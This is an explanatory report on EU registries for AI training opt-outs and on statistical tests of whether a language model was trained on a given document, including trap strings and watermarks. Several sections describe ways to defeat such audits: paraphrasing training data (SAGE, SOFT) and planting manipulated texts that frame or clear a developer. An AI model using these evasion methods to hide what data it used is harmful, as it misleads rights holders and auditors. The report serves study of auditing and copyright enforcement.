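The study also says that fingerprinting allows "work-level identification", a claim that is harder to defend. Keller, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), who were themselves building a registry on ISCC, point out in *CommonsDB feasibility study Part 1* that an ISCC code identifies a particular digital file. It can show that two files are similar but not that they are versions of the same work. The flood article and its Hungarian translation would probably need separate entries, and a photographer who wants to protect crops of her picture may have to register each crop.

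*Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the recommended design, which has two layers. Rights holders would register through bodies that already deal with them, such as collecting societies or national offices. The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which manages EU trade marks, would run a central service that answers lookups across all of them. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study proposes a pilot before any wider rollout, and the Commission has announced plans for one with the EUIPO. A separate lookup would let developers exclude whole websites before crawling, much like robots.txt.

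The registry would not store works, sell licences or decide who owns a work. It would complement existing opt-outs, so developers would still have to read robots.txt and file metadata. The study sets out indicative cost scenarios and procedures for disputes. OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, reports in its notice *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* that the Commission will consider its next steps alongside the EUIPO's work on copyright databases.

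The United Kingdom considered a similar registry in its 2024 consultation on AI and copyright, but shelved the plan after many respondents objected that individuals and small businesses could not opt out every work on every platform. Registering by content reduces that burden because one entry covers many copies, but a photographer still has to register each picture.

### CommonsDB

CommonsDB is a registry piloted with EU funding until 2026. It records permissions rather than restrictions, by identifying works that are in the public domain or under an open licence. Over 18 months it collected about 6.5 million declarations, against a target of five million, from five suppliers, including the Rijksmuseum and the Swedish branch of Wikimedia. Suppliers sign each declaration with a certificate that identifies them, and the ISCC code links the declaration to the file.

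Users can keep a complete, continuously updated copy of the registry on their own machines instead of sending every lookup to a central server. The project demonstrated this on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. A full ISCC code is 32 bytes, so 6.5 million codes need about 200 megabytes and a billion would need 32 gigabytes. Local copies address Bitkom's complaints about outages and delay, at least for this design. They also let a developer check its data without revealing what it has collected.

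The pilot is weaker evidence for how a registry of restrictions would work. Five established cultural organisations are easier to check than a million photographers and authors. CommonsDB also started with images and admits only openly licensed or public domain material, so nobody loses access when it makes a mistake. It is also small. Wikimedia Commons alone had more than 117 million files in 2025, about 18 times as many as the registry holds.

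CommonsDB could still reduce over-blocking. If a developer finds that a photograph on a restricted newspaper site matches an openly licensed entry in CommonsDB, the developer has a reason not to apply the newspaper's restriction to other copies. The decision is harder when two registries have opposite entries for the same picture.

### Cost, compliance and false claims

STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, a short notice from an association of academic publishers, calls the proposed registry expensive to build and maintain and says it would not settle whether AI companies comply. The CommonsDB figures suggest that storing and searching codes would be a small part of the expense. Checking identities, helping small rights holders register and handling disputes would probably cost much more. These costs grow with the number of claimants.

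Coverage matters as much as cost. If rights holders register a tenth of the works they want to restrict, and the matcher finds 90% of the copies of registered works, the registry catches 9% of the copies they want to restrict. A large agency can register its whole archive automatically, while an amateur photographer may never hear of the registry.

A registry can make it harder for a developer to claim that a reservation was impossible to find, though it cannot force the developer to look anything up. In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act already requires providers to have a policy for identifying reservations. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that its AI Office supervises compliance by all providers of general-purpose models, including those that did not sign the Code of Practice. A dated public entry would show that the reservation existed when the developer collected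 the work, if a lookup at the time would have returned a match. Outside the EU, the entry would have less legal force.

False claims are the hardest problem, and content codes make them more damaging because a false entry in a content registry blocks every matching copy, while one in Spawning's registry blocks a single address. Bitkom objects that a verified signature shows who made a claim but not whether that person owns the work. For example, an image library might register its photograph of a nineteenth-century painting as restricted after a museum has released its own photograph of the same painting through CommonsDB. The two photographs will look almost alike, so each entry will match both. EU law generally gives no new copyright in a plain reproduction of an out-of-copyright painting, so the museum is probably right, but a program that finds both entries cannot determine that.

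Supporters of registries answer that the people who handle registrations should know the field. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, propose many registries, each run by organisations that can verify claims and correct errors, with the EUIPO setting standards and certifying them. Posth works for Liccium, which develops ISCC-based registry software, so the proposal would benefit his company. It is still a sensible way to catch false claims, since a photographers' association can more easily notice that a stranger has registered a member's portfolio. It won't help creators who belong to no association as much. The EU studies have also not settled who would govern the registries.

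Identity checks also discourage bulk fraud, because somebody who registered thousands of Wikimedia pictures as restricted would have to sign every entry, and one complaint could expose all of them. Honest mistakes are harder to deter. Heirs disagree, contracts transfer rights without anyone updating a database, and two stock agencies may sell the same photograph. De Champris, writing for the trade association CCIA, objects on these grounds to metadata in files, which can't follow changes of ownership and leaves duplicates with conflicting signals. A registry improves on metadata because the owner can correct one record instead of every copy, but only if someone reports the change.

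STM, which represents publishers, is sceptical of registries, while *Key Issues* (2026), a consultation submission to the Commission from Creative Commons, which promotes sharing, proposes a standard and an EU registry for opt-outs. For now, a developer can best limit the damage from a false claim by treating a registry match as provisional. It can leave the item out of the next training run, record the entry responsible and restore the item if someone successfully disputes the claim. A wrongly excluded picture is easy to restore in a later run, but a restricted picture is hard to remove from a finished model. A rights holder who suspects that a developer ignored the registry must also first show that the work was in the training data.

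## Testing whether a model was trained on a given document

Searching the developer's training data would settle the question, but developers rarely publish it, so the alternative is to look for traces of the document in the trained model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined the basic task, membership inference, as deciding whether a record was in a model's training data, given access to the model's answers. Its experiments used classifiers, including some trained on hospital records. Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models, where most tests start by measuring how well the model predicts a text.

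### How predictable a text is

A language model processes a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that after "The river" it gives "rose" a probability of 0.2, then "four" 0.05 and "metres" 0.5. The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005. These products become tiny as the text gets longer, so researchers add up the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead and divide by the number of tokens. Here the sum is −5.3, or about −1.8 per token. An average closer to 0 means the text is more predictable to the model.

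Training on a document raises the average log-probability the model assigns to the document's tokens, so the simplest test flags every text whose average is above some cut-off. But the differences in predictability between texts are much larger than the change from one round of training. A model can easily predict a shop's standard returns policy without having trained on that shop's page, while an article full of unusual place names stays hard to predict even after training.

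Some tests try to correct for this without using another model. He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the common ones in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. The zlib test accounts for how much ordinary compression software can shrink the text. Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, because an unseen text probably contains a few words to which the model gave very low probability.

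The more direct correction uses a reference model, which is a comparable model that did not train on the document. The test subtracts the reference model's average from the target model's. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, per token. With invented numbers:

| Text | Target model | Reference model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns policy, not in the training data | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
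| Flood article, in the training data | −2.9 | −3.1 | +0.2 |

The simplest test would pick the returns policy, and the ratio correctly picks the flood article.

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training document above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Somebody who wants to accuse a developer needs a different figure, the share of training documents detected at a 1% false-positive rate. The tester sets the cut-off so that only one unseen document in 100 scores above it, then counts the share of training documents above it. Guessing would detect 1% of them.

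A test can have a decent AUC and still identify few training documents without also flagging unseen ones. If training raises every document's score slightly while unseen documents' scores vary widely, a training document will usually score higher than an unseen one, but the highest scores will include both kinds.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

Measuring how training on a document affects a model requires the same model trained without that document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came very close to this with OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which had published the training data and its order. The model was first trained on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated mid-training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, but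 replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They could then compare their model with the institute's released model, which was trained without those documents.

The documents were mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Banaei and colleagues sorted them into 7,814 pairs from the same kind of source, with similar length and similar predictability before mid-training. They chose by coin flip which document of each pair went into the training data, so topic, date and style could not reveal which one was used. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, where the chosen document appeared in the training data once.

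Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average, compared with the document's unseen partner. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more likelihood than its partner. With the twin as the reference model, the ratio test had an AUC of 0.767 but detected only 3.8% of the training documents at a 1% false-positive rate.

The gap between these figures comes from the unseen documents, which also became more likely because the model had trained on similar ones. Some gained much more than others. Unseen arXiv papers gained 0.042 per token over the twin, while being in the training data added only 0.023 to an arXiv paper.

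Nobody outside this experiment would have a twin, so Banaei and colleagues also tried weaker references:

| Reference model | AUC | Training documents caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same recipe and data in a different random order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Published model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
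| None, simplest test | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |

The second row is almost as good as the first, but it needs the developer's exact mixture of data. A rights holder testing a closed model is unlikely to do better than the third row and may not match it.

Better statistics improve detection somewhat. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its own noise raised detection with the twin from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate cut-off for each kind of document instead raised it to 16.5%, and doing both raised it to 31.4%. With separate cut-offs, the plain ratio caught 52% of the short, formulaic StackExchange posts and 5.5% of the arXiv papers. The experiment tested only one fairly small model and included no newspaper articles or novels.

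### When most of the documents were never used

Suppose a newspaper tests 1,000 articles and the developer trained on 100 of them. With a 3.8% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the test flags about 4 of those 100 articles and 9 of the other 900. Only about 30% of the flagged articles (3.8/12.8) were used in training. The table repeats the calculation for the better versions of the test, and for a case where the developer trained on only one document in 500.

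| Version of the test, with the twin | Caught at 1% false positives | Positive result right, 1 in 10 used | Positive result right, 1 in 500 used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ratio | 3.8% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Adjusted for noise | 8.8% | 49% | 1.7% |
| Separate cut-offs | 16.5% | 65% | 3.2% |
| Both | 31.4% | 78% | 5.9% |

Even the result in the bottom row would be weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular article, and obtaining it requires a reference model that no rights holder has.

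### Repeats, later training and changes of format

A popular article may appear in the training data many times. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers repeatedly and found that the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. With one cut-off for these papers, the test caught 6% of them after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. Each of the larger figures depends on about 100 pairs, so one or two unseen papers determine the cut-off and the percentages are rough. A developer that deduplicates its data and removes nine of ten reposts of the flood article also removes most of the rights holder's evidence that it used the article.

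Traces of a document also fade as training continues. Papers and posts introduced during roughly the first sixth of mid-training kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, saw the same fading in models they trained from scratch with randomly chosen passages inserted. Passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorization in the final model, and a larger training set weakened memorization of every kind of passage.

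Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions before releasing it. Banaei and colleagues put both twins through the institute's full procedure for this training. Afterward, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697 and the test picked out a partly different set of documents. A developer therefore cannot rely on this training to remove the evidence.

Edited text was surprisingly easy to detect in one experiment. Banaei and colleagues took Wikipedia pages that were already in the training data, edited them so that between 0% and more than 75% of the words were new, and added the edited versions. The test's AUC was 0.950 for these pages, compared with 0.957 for pages added again unchanged. But the experiment measured whether further exposure to familiar material leaves a trace, and the test scored the edited versions, not the originals. The result therefore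 does not show whether a newspaper could use its original article to detect that a developer had trained on an edited copy.

The team also tested the effect of file format. For each of 278 pairs of arXiv papers, they inserted text from one paper's LaTeX source, the code that scientists write their papers in, and kept the other paper as text from a PDF. In the first analysis, the twin told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.84, even though it had trained on neither paper, because LaTeX and PDF text look different. This false signal disappeared when the team scored both papers in the same format. The effect of training on the LaTeX text was then only about 35% as large when measured on the PDF version, with a margin of error from 10% to 53%. A rights holder who tests with her own PDF may therefore miss most of the effect of training on a web version with the same words.

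### Why earlier tests looked better

Many earlier studies reported higher figures because their training documents and unseen documents differed in other ways. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from 2023 onward as unseen ones. A test can rule out an article about a 2023 event because it is too new for an older model, without detecting any training. Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model beat the best published tests on several such benchmarks.

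On WikiMIA, He and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.64 for the simplest test and 0.66 for Min-K%, using an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. On the matched pairs from OLMo 2, the same tests scored 0.519 and 0.527. Date is not the only possible reason for the gap, because the models and training stages also differ. Matching on date may not be enough. Banaei and colleagues report that Min-K% still averages an AUC of 0.66 on *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that matches documents on date, quality and vocabulary but not on predictability.

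The same doubt about dates applies to tests for commercial models, many of which return text without probabilities. A test by He and colleagues estimates the missing probabilities from how close in meaning the model's chosen word is to the real one, and matches the simplest test's AUC of 0.64 on WikiMIA. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the beginning of a document, ask for many continuations and measure how many runs of words match the real ending. This reached an AUC of about 0.64 on WikiMIA with versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the newer GPT-4o was harder to test. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with dates and used WikiMIA because few other benchmarks suit closed models. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes most of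 these text-only methods as rules of thumb without a proper statistical basis.

### Can anyone establish the false-positive rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better benchmarks would not solve the problem. To show that a result is unlikely to be a false alarm, the accuser must know how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the document out. That would mean retraining the model without the document, probably many times, on a data set the accuser has never seen.

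Testers usually estimate the false-positive rate from other documents that they know to be unseen. Zhang and colleagues object that this doesn't measure the chance of a false positive for the particular document in question. A model might predict the flood article unusually well without having been trained on it, and testing a thousand other unseen articles would not reveal this. Documents from after the model's training cut-off also differ in date from the document in question. Choosing documents from just before and just after the cut-off reduces the difference, but limits the test to a few weeks of publications. The developer may also have collected the newspaper's site a year earlier, in which case none of those articles was in the training data.

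The OLMo 2 experiment supports much of this argument. Adjusting each score for noise makes it resemble a standard statistical score, for which a textbook cut-off should flag 1% of unseen documents. The cut-off flagged 48%, because training on related documents had also raised the scores of unseen ones. Banaei and colleagues could correct the cut-off only because they had a matched set of documents they knew were unseen.

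The retrained reference model weakens the claim that nobody can estimate the rate, at least for a model with a fully published training recipe. It does not help much with closed models. A court that could order a developer to train a reference model could more easily order it to search its training data for the article.

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence that avoid the problem: random marks the owner plants before publication, and long passages the model reproduces.

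### Testing a collection

A newspaper with a large archive can ask whether the developer used its articles in general, which is much easier to answer. Differences too small to be useful for one document add up over many, provided they all point in the same direction. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Comparing the average scores of 20 training documents and 20 unseen ones gave an AUC of 0.990.

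A 5% chance of a false alarm is high for an accusation, but testing more documents can lower it. By the same standard formula, lowering it to 0.1% would take a little over 30 pairs with the twin, or roughly 200 with the published model from before mid-training. A newspaper could easily supply that many articles, but a photographer or novelist with a handful of works could not.

Unseen documents that match the ones being tested are hard to find. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that were not in the training data with unseen StackExchange posts, and the test wrongly reported the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding documents makes this error worse, because the difference between the two sources adds up in the same way as a real trace of training.

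Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, tries to find comparable documents in the owner's own files. The tester combines several membership tests into one score per document, then uses a statistical test to check whether the suspect documents score higher than similar ones the owner has never released, such as early drafts of the same articles.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model may assign it a higher probability even without having trained on it. Their main objection is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages use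 that name. The newspaper's flood article has the same problem on a smaller scale if other sites quote it.

If a model trained on an aggregator's full copy of a newspaper article, a positive test result correctly shows that the training data contained the newspaper's work. It does not show that the developer's crawler ignored the newspaper's robots.txt, so whether the result is a false alarm depends on which of the two is being claimed. No test on the finished model can show which website a text came from, so a rights holder who wants to prove that a developer broke a location-based restriction also needs crawl logs or similar records.

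### Training on a rewritten copy

In nearly all of these experiments, the tester had the exact text used in training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, asked what happens when the developer rewrites the text before training. They imagine a dispute in which a rights holder presents a test result, the developer may have paraphrased its training data, and the judge cannot see that data.

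The rewriting method SAGE splits each document into prose and structural parts such as headings, citations and code. It keeps the structural parts and has a language model write three paraphrases of each piece of prose. SAGE then picks the paraphrase that best combines a similar meaning with few shared words. A harsher variant, SAGE-R, also removes the structural parts, names, numbers and dates.

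Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model (trained it further on a small data set) separately on the original texts and on each kind of rewrite. They then ran nine tests using the original texts, as a rights holder would. One test uses only the words in the documents and never queries the model. It scored close to 0.5 throughout, so topic and vocabulary alone did not distinguish the training documents from the others. The table averages the results over five collections, from arXiv papers to web pages.

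| Result | Trained on originals | Trained on SAGE rewrites | Trained on SAGE-R rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC, average of the eight tests that query the model | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| AUC, ratio to a reference model | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Caught at 1% false positives, ratio | 17% | 6% | 2% |

If the developer used one document in ten, a positive result from the ratio test would be right about 66% of the time for the originals and 39% for the SAGE rewrites.

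These figures come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of new parameters and leaving the existing ones unchanged. When Ertan and colleagues updated all the model's parameters, every test did better. Rewriting still lowered the scores, but the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. They argue that this remaining signal is poor evidence because rewriting shifts the scores, so a judge would not know where to put the cut-off.

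The model in this experiment was trained on the documents three times, whereas large-scale pretraining typically uses each document only once or a few times, so the signal there would start out weaker. But the experiment may understate how well the tests can work, because its reference model was an unrelated one with 7 billion parameters. A tester who knows which public model a developer fine-tuned could use that model as the reference, and the OLMo 2 results show how much a closer reference can help.

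Companies that routinely rephrase web pages weaken the tests in the same way, even if they aren't trying to hide anything, unless they also train on the originals. *SOFT* (2025) weakens the tests deliberately by rewriting only selected fine-tuning examples. It reports about as much protection as rewriting everything, with less damage to the model. In Ertan and colleagues' own comparison, it weakened the tests less than SAGE did.

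### Traces that survive rewriting

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports a more robust signal. Its method, ADRA, trains a copy of the suspect model a little further by repeatedly giving it the beginning of each document and rewarding it for producing something close to the real ending. Yin and colleagues expected this to work better for documents that had left some trace in the model. To avoid simply teaching the copy the answers, ADRA compares each attempt with a pool of endings from several documents and rewards the closest match.

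In the most relevant test, the team randomly split competition mathematics problems into training and unseen groups. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which the training group made up 10% of the data.

| Test | AUC, trained on originals | AUC, trained on paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADRA | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ADRA+, which also uses the model's probabilities | 0.71 | 0.69 |
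| Ratio to a reference model | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Simplest test | 0.54 | 0.50 |

ADRA hardly changed, while the ratio test lost half its advantage over guessing. On another set of problems, ADRA+ reached 0.86 with both originals and paraphrases, but all the unseen problems in that set came from a later year. The pretraining results are weaker evidence about rewritten training data, because the models had trained on the original texts and the team paraphrased only the text it tested. For book excerpts, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

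Yin and colleagues report only AUC, so it is unclear how many documents ADRA would detect at a low false-positive rate. ADRA also requires access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used on closed models unless the developer cooperates.

Wei and colleagues studied what models remember from paraphrases, rather than testing for one text. They trained models on many reworded versions of invented biographies, and the models could often supply details such as a person's university when asked. With many repetitions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases answered better from a name alone than one trained on exact copies. But models trained on paraphrased exam questions failed to answer the original questions, so the effect depends on the material.

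Facts that a model remembers have limited value in a copyright claim. A model that can report that a boat rescued eleven people may have learned this from the newspaper making the claim, a rival paper or the fire service. Invented biographies avoid this problem because their details appear nowhere else.

### Counting paraphrases as training data

One response is to test whether the training data included a given text or something very close to it, rather than that exact text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership a blurred target, since web text is full of near-duplicates and a reworded document can still carry sensitive information. Existing tests already detect close matches to some extent. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that the tests often flag unseen items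 that closely resemble a training item. They warned that a developer on trial could discredit an auditor by demonstrating this, and concluded that the tests can identify a group of similar items but not the one the developer used.

Many of these errors would become correct answers under the broader definition. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Really is a Member?* that the tests would still be unreliable, because an outsider could manipulate them by planting text on the web. They tried four definitions of "close": identical text, a shared run of seven tokens, a small edit distance, and a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between embeddings.

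One attack can frame an innocent developer. It starts from a text that counts as close to the target under the agreed definition, then replaces tokens one at a time until the text falls just outside that definition, choosing replacements that keep the model's internal response as similar as possible. A model that trains on the result behaves as if it had trained on the target, although by the definition it did not. The attack also works in reverse, producing texts that count as close but leave hardly any trace in a model trained on them.

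Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 100,000 ordinary texts plus 500 test texts, and held out another 500. They planted one manipulated text for each text that counted as training data and ten for each text that did not. The table shows results for the ratio test on a collection of texts containing personal data.

| Definition of "close" | AUC before the attack | AUC after the attack |
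| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared run of seven tokens | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Small edit distance | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Similar embedding | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Identical text | 0.63 | 0.02 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the test is wrong most of the time. Dataset inference also failed. With the seven-token definition and no attack, it gave a p-value (the chance of so large a difference if the developer had not used the texts) of 0.007 for real training data and 0.952 for unseen data. After the attack, the values were 0.999 and below 0.001, so the test missed the real training data and wrongly identified the unseen data as training data.

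Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that the problem gets worse as tests improve. If an attacker can find planted texts that imitate the effect of real ones closely enough, a test that beats guessing on clean data does worse than guessing, by a similar margin, on manipulated data.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the planted texts made up as much as a twentieth of a small fine-tuning set, and the researchers did not try the attack on pretraining, where an attacker's ten texts would be among billions. Some of the failures also come from the definitions. If someone drops every seventh word of the flood article, the result shares no run of seven words with the original, so it does not count as close, but any reader would call it a copy. A test that reports the article as training data then counts as wrong under the definition, even though it is right in the sense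 that a copyright court would care about. Dropping tokens at regular intervals, a simple version of this trick, lowered the ratio test's AUC from 0.65 to 0.25.

The seven-token definition also wrongly counts a page as close when it shares only the phrase "according to a spokesperson for the fire service" with the article. An embedding cut-off avoids both mistakes but would probably count the rival newspaper's independent report as a copy. A definition suited to enforcing restrictions would have to track whether the protected expression was copied, and none of the four does.

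## Marks planted in content before publication

Ordinary membership tests are poor proof because nobody outside the company knows how the model would have scored the flood article if it had not been trained on it. An owner can avoid this problem by adding a random mark to the article before publication, such as a string of characters or a random choice between synonyms.

### The rank test

Suppose the newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of 20 characters, picks one at random and hides it in the code of every article page. It keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the newspaper measures how well the model predicts each string and ranks all 1,000.

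If the developer never used the articles, nothing connects the model to the lottery. The model may find some strings easier than others, for instance one with many repeated letters, but the lottery was equally likely to pick any of them. The published string therefore has the same chance of landing in each of the 1,000 places, and exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. With *M* unpublished strings, the chance of doing at least this well by luck is:

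*p* = (1 + number of unpublished strings that score at least as high) / (*M* + 1)

If three of 999 unpublished strings beat the published one, *p* is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. With *M* unpublished strings, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*M* + 1), so a false-alarm rate of one in a million needs 999,999 of them. The newspaper only has to run the queries for these strings.

Zhang and colleagues reject ordinary membership tests as proof but accept this one because it meets two conditions. First, the owner draws the published item at random from a known set, so the unpublished items show how the model responds to items it was not trained on. Second, publishing the item leaves the rest of the web unchanged, because nobody reviews or discusses a meaningless string.

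The newspaper must be able to show that the draw was fair. Otherwise it could publish an easy string and compare it with 999 hard ones. Depositing the full list with a notary before the draw would prevent this.

The rank test controls false alarms, but it detects training only if the model has memorized the mark. Most research on marks is therefore about making models memorize them.

### Copyright traps

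Mapmakers have added invented streets to their maps, and dictionary editors have added invented names, to catch people who copy their work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. Their partners were training CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 3 trillion tokens. Before training began, Meeus and colleagues inserted a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books, repeating it up to 1,000 times at random places. In most books the trap was a passage that another language model had written, and in the others it was an excerpt from the book itself.

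On books without traps, two existing tests had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, barely better than guessing. The table shows the AUC for the machine-written traps, using the ratio to a reference model.

| Copies of the trap in the book | 25 tokens long | 50 tokens long | 100 tokens long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

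Only the longest trap with the most copies, 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times, worked reasonably well. It adds 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment, so it roughly doubles the book's length. Excerpts from the book worked no better than machine-written text, and 100 copies of a 50-token excerpt gave an AUC of 0.49. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

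Even an AUC of 0.75 is weak evidence for one book. In a rank test against 999 unpublished traps, the published trap would rank below about 250 of them on average, giving an average *p* of about 0.25. A publisher with 100 marked books could combine the results. By chance, its traps would rank above 50% of the unpublished ones on average, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an average of 75% would be overwhelming evidence.

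Repeating a trap, such as a strange paragraph, a thousand times would spoil a novel for readers, but a website can hide the copies. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page, and the crawler software that Common Crawl also uses collected it. A news publisher could hide one copy on each of 1,000 article pages.

Traps are vulnerable to deduplication because they are repeated. Document-level deduplication doesn't remove them, but some developers also delete any passage of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the data, which would remove a 100-token trap. Traps under 50 tokens would not be deleted, but the model barely memorizes them.

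### Random strings and lookalike letters

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, put the same mark on a whole collection of documents and tested it against marks drawn in the same way but never published. One kind of mark was a random string at the end of every document. The other replaced letters with characters from other alphabets that look identical on screen, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", so that the model receives unusual tokens.

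The stronger version picks the letters to replace at random, separately for each word. With 256 marked documents, it worked about as well as a random string of 20 characters. If several publishers use lookalike letters, however, their marks weaken each other because the model adapts to oddly spelled words in general, a problem random strings did not have.

In small models trained on up to 12 billion tokens, marking more documents strengthened the mark up to about 200 documents, after which the length of the string mattered more. More training data weakened the mark in a model with 70 million parameters but had almost no effect in one with 410 million.

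Wei and colleagues tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using strings that were in its training data by accident. The 341 billion training tokens included StackExchange posts, some of which contain hashes. Because hashes look like random strings, the researchers could compare them with random strings that BLOOM had never seen. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than 90 times. One 128-character hash was ten standard deviations from the unseen strings after 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but gave weak results because nearly all the copies were in one document.

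Ninety pages is a modest number for a newspaper, but current training sets are often more than ten times larger than BLOOM's, and larger models may not fully compensate. The test also needs the probability the model gives each token, which many commercial services do not return.

### Fuzzy traps and mosaic memory

An owner can make a trap harder to delete by varying its copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing its own 100-token trap and nine variants in which some tokens were replaced with others that fit the context. They then tested whether the model recognised the original trap.

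They also measured the longest run of tokens shared by any two of the ten copies, since this determines whether the 50-token rule would delete them. Replacing tokens at random places leaves some long runs intact, while spreading the replacements evenly breaks them up.

| Tokens replaced in each altered copy | AUC, random places | Longest shared run | AUC, even spacing | Longest shared run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
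| None (ten exact copies) | 0.90 | 100 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 | 0.86 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 | 0.83 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.65 | 6 |
| Original only, one copy | 0.59 | – | 0.59 | – |

Replacing four evenly spaced tokens cuts the average longest run to 41 tokens, so the 50-token rule would usually miss the trap, but the AUC falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. Even with 32 tokens replaced, the altered copies clearly increase memorization of the original. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory because the model assembles a passage from overlapping fragments.

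The high AUCs come from fine-tuning on only 8.7 million tokens. In full pretraining, Meeus and colleagues got an AUC of 0.55 with ten exact copies of a trap of the same length. The fuzzy trap experiment is good evidence of how altered copies compare with exact ones, but it gives little evidence of how many copies an owner would need.

Near-copies also occur naturally. Shilov and colleagues searched The Pile, a widely used training collection, for near-copies of 2,000 passages that appear in it 32 to 1,024 times. Almost 30% had at least one near-copy with at most four of 100 tokens changed. For about 10% of the passages, these near-copies outnumbered the exact ones. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only passages that themselves occurred more than once. Earlier studies of how repetition affects memorization counted only exact copies, so they may have attributed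 to those copies an effect that near-copies partly caused.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested four other models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, in the journal version, *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They expressed the effect of each altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. The first two rows of the table cover all four models, and the other rows cover only GPT-Neo 1.3B.

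| Change to the 100-token passage | Effect, compared with an exact copy |
| --- | --- |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between runs of 20 | 0.83 |
| Runs of 20 scattered through the training data | 0.48 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |
| Paraphrased by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
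| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |

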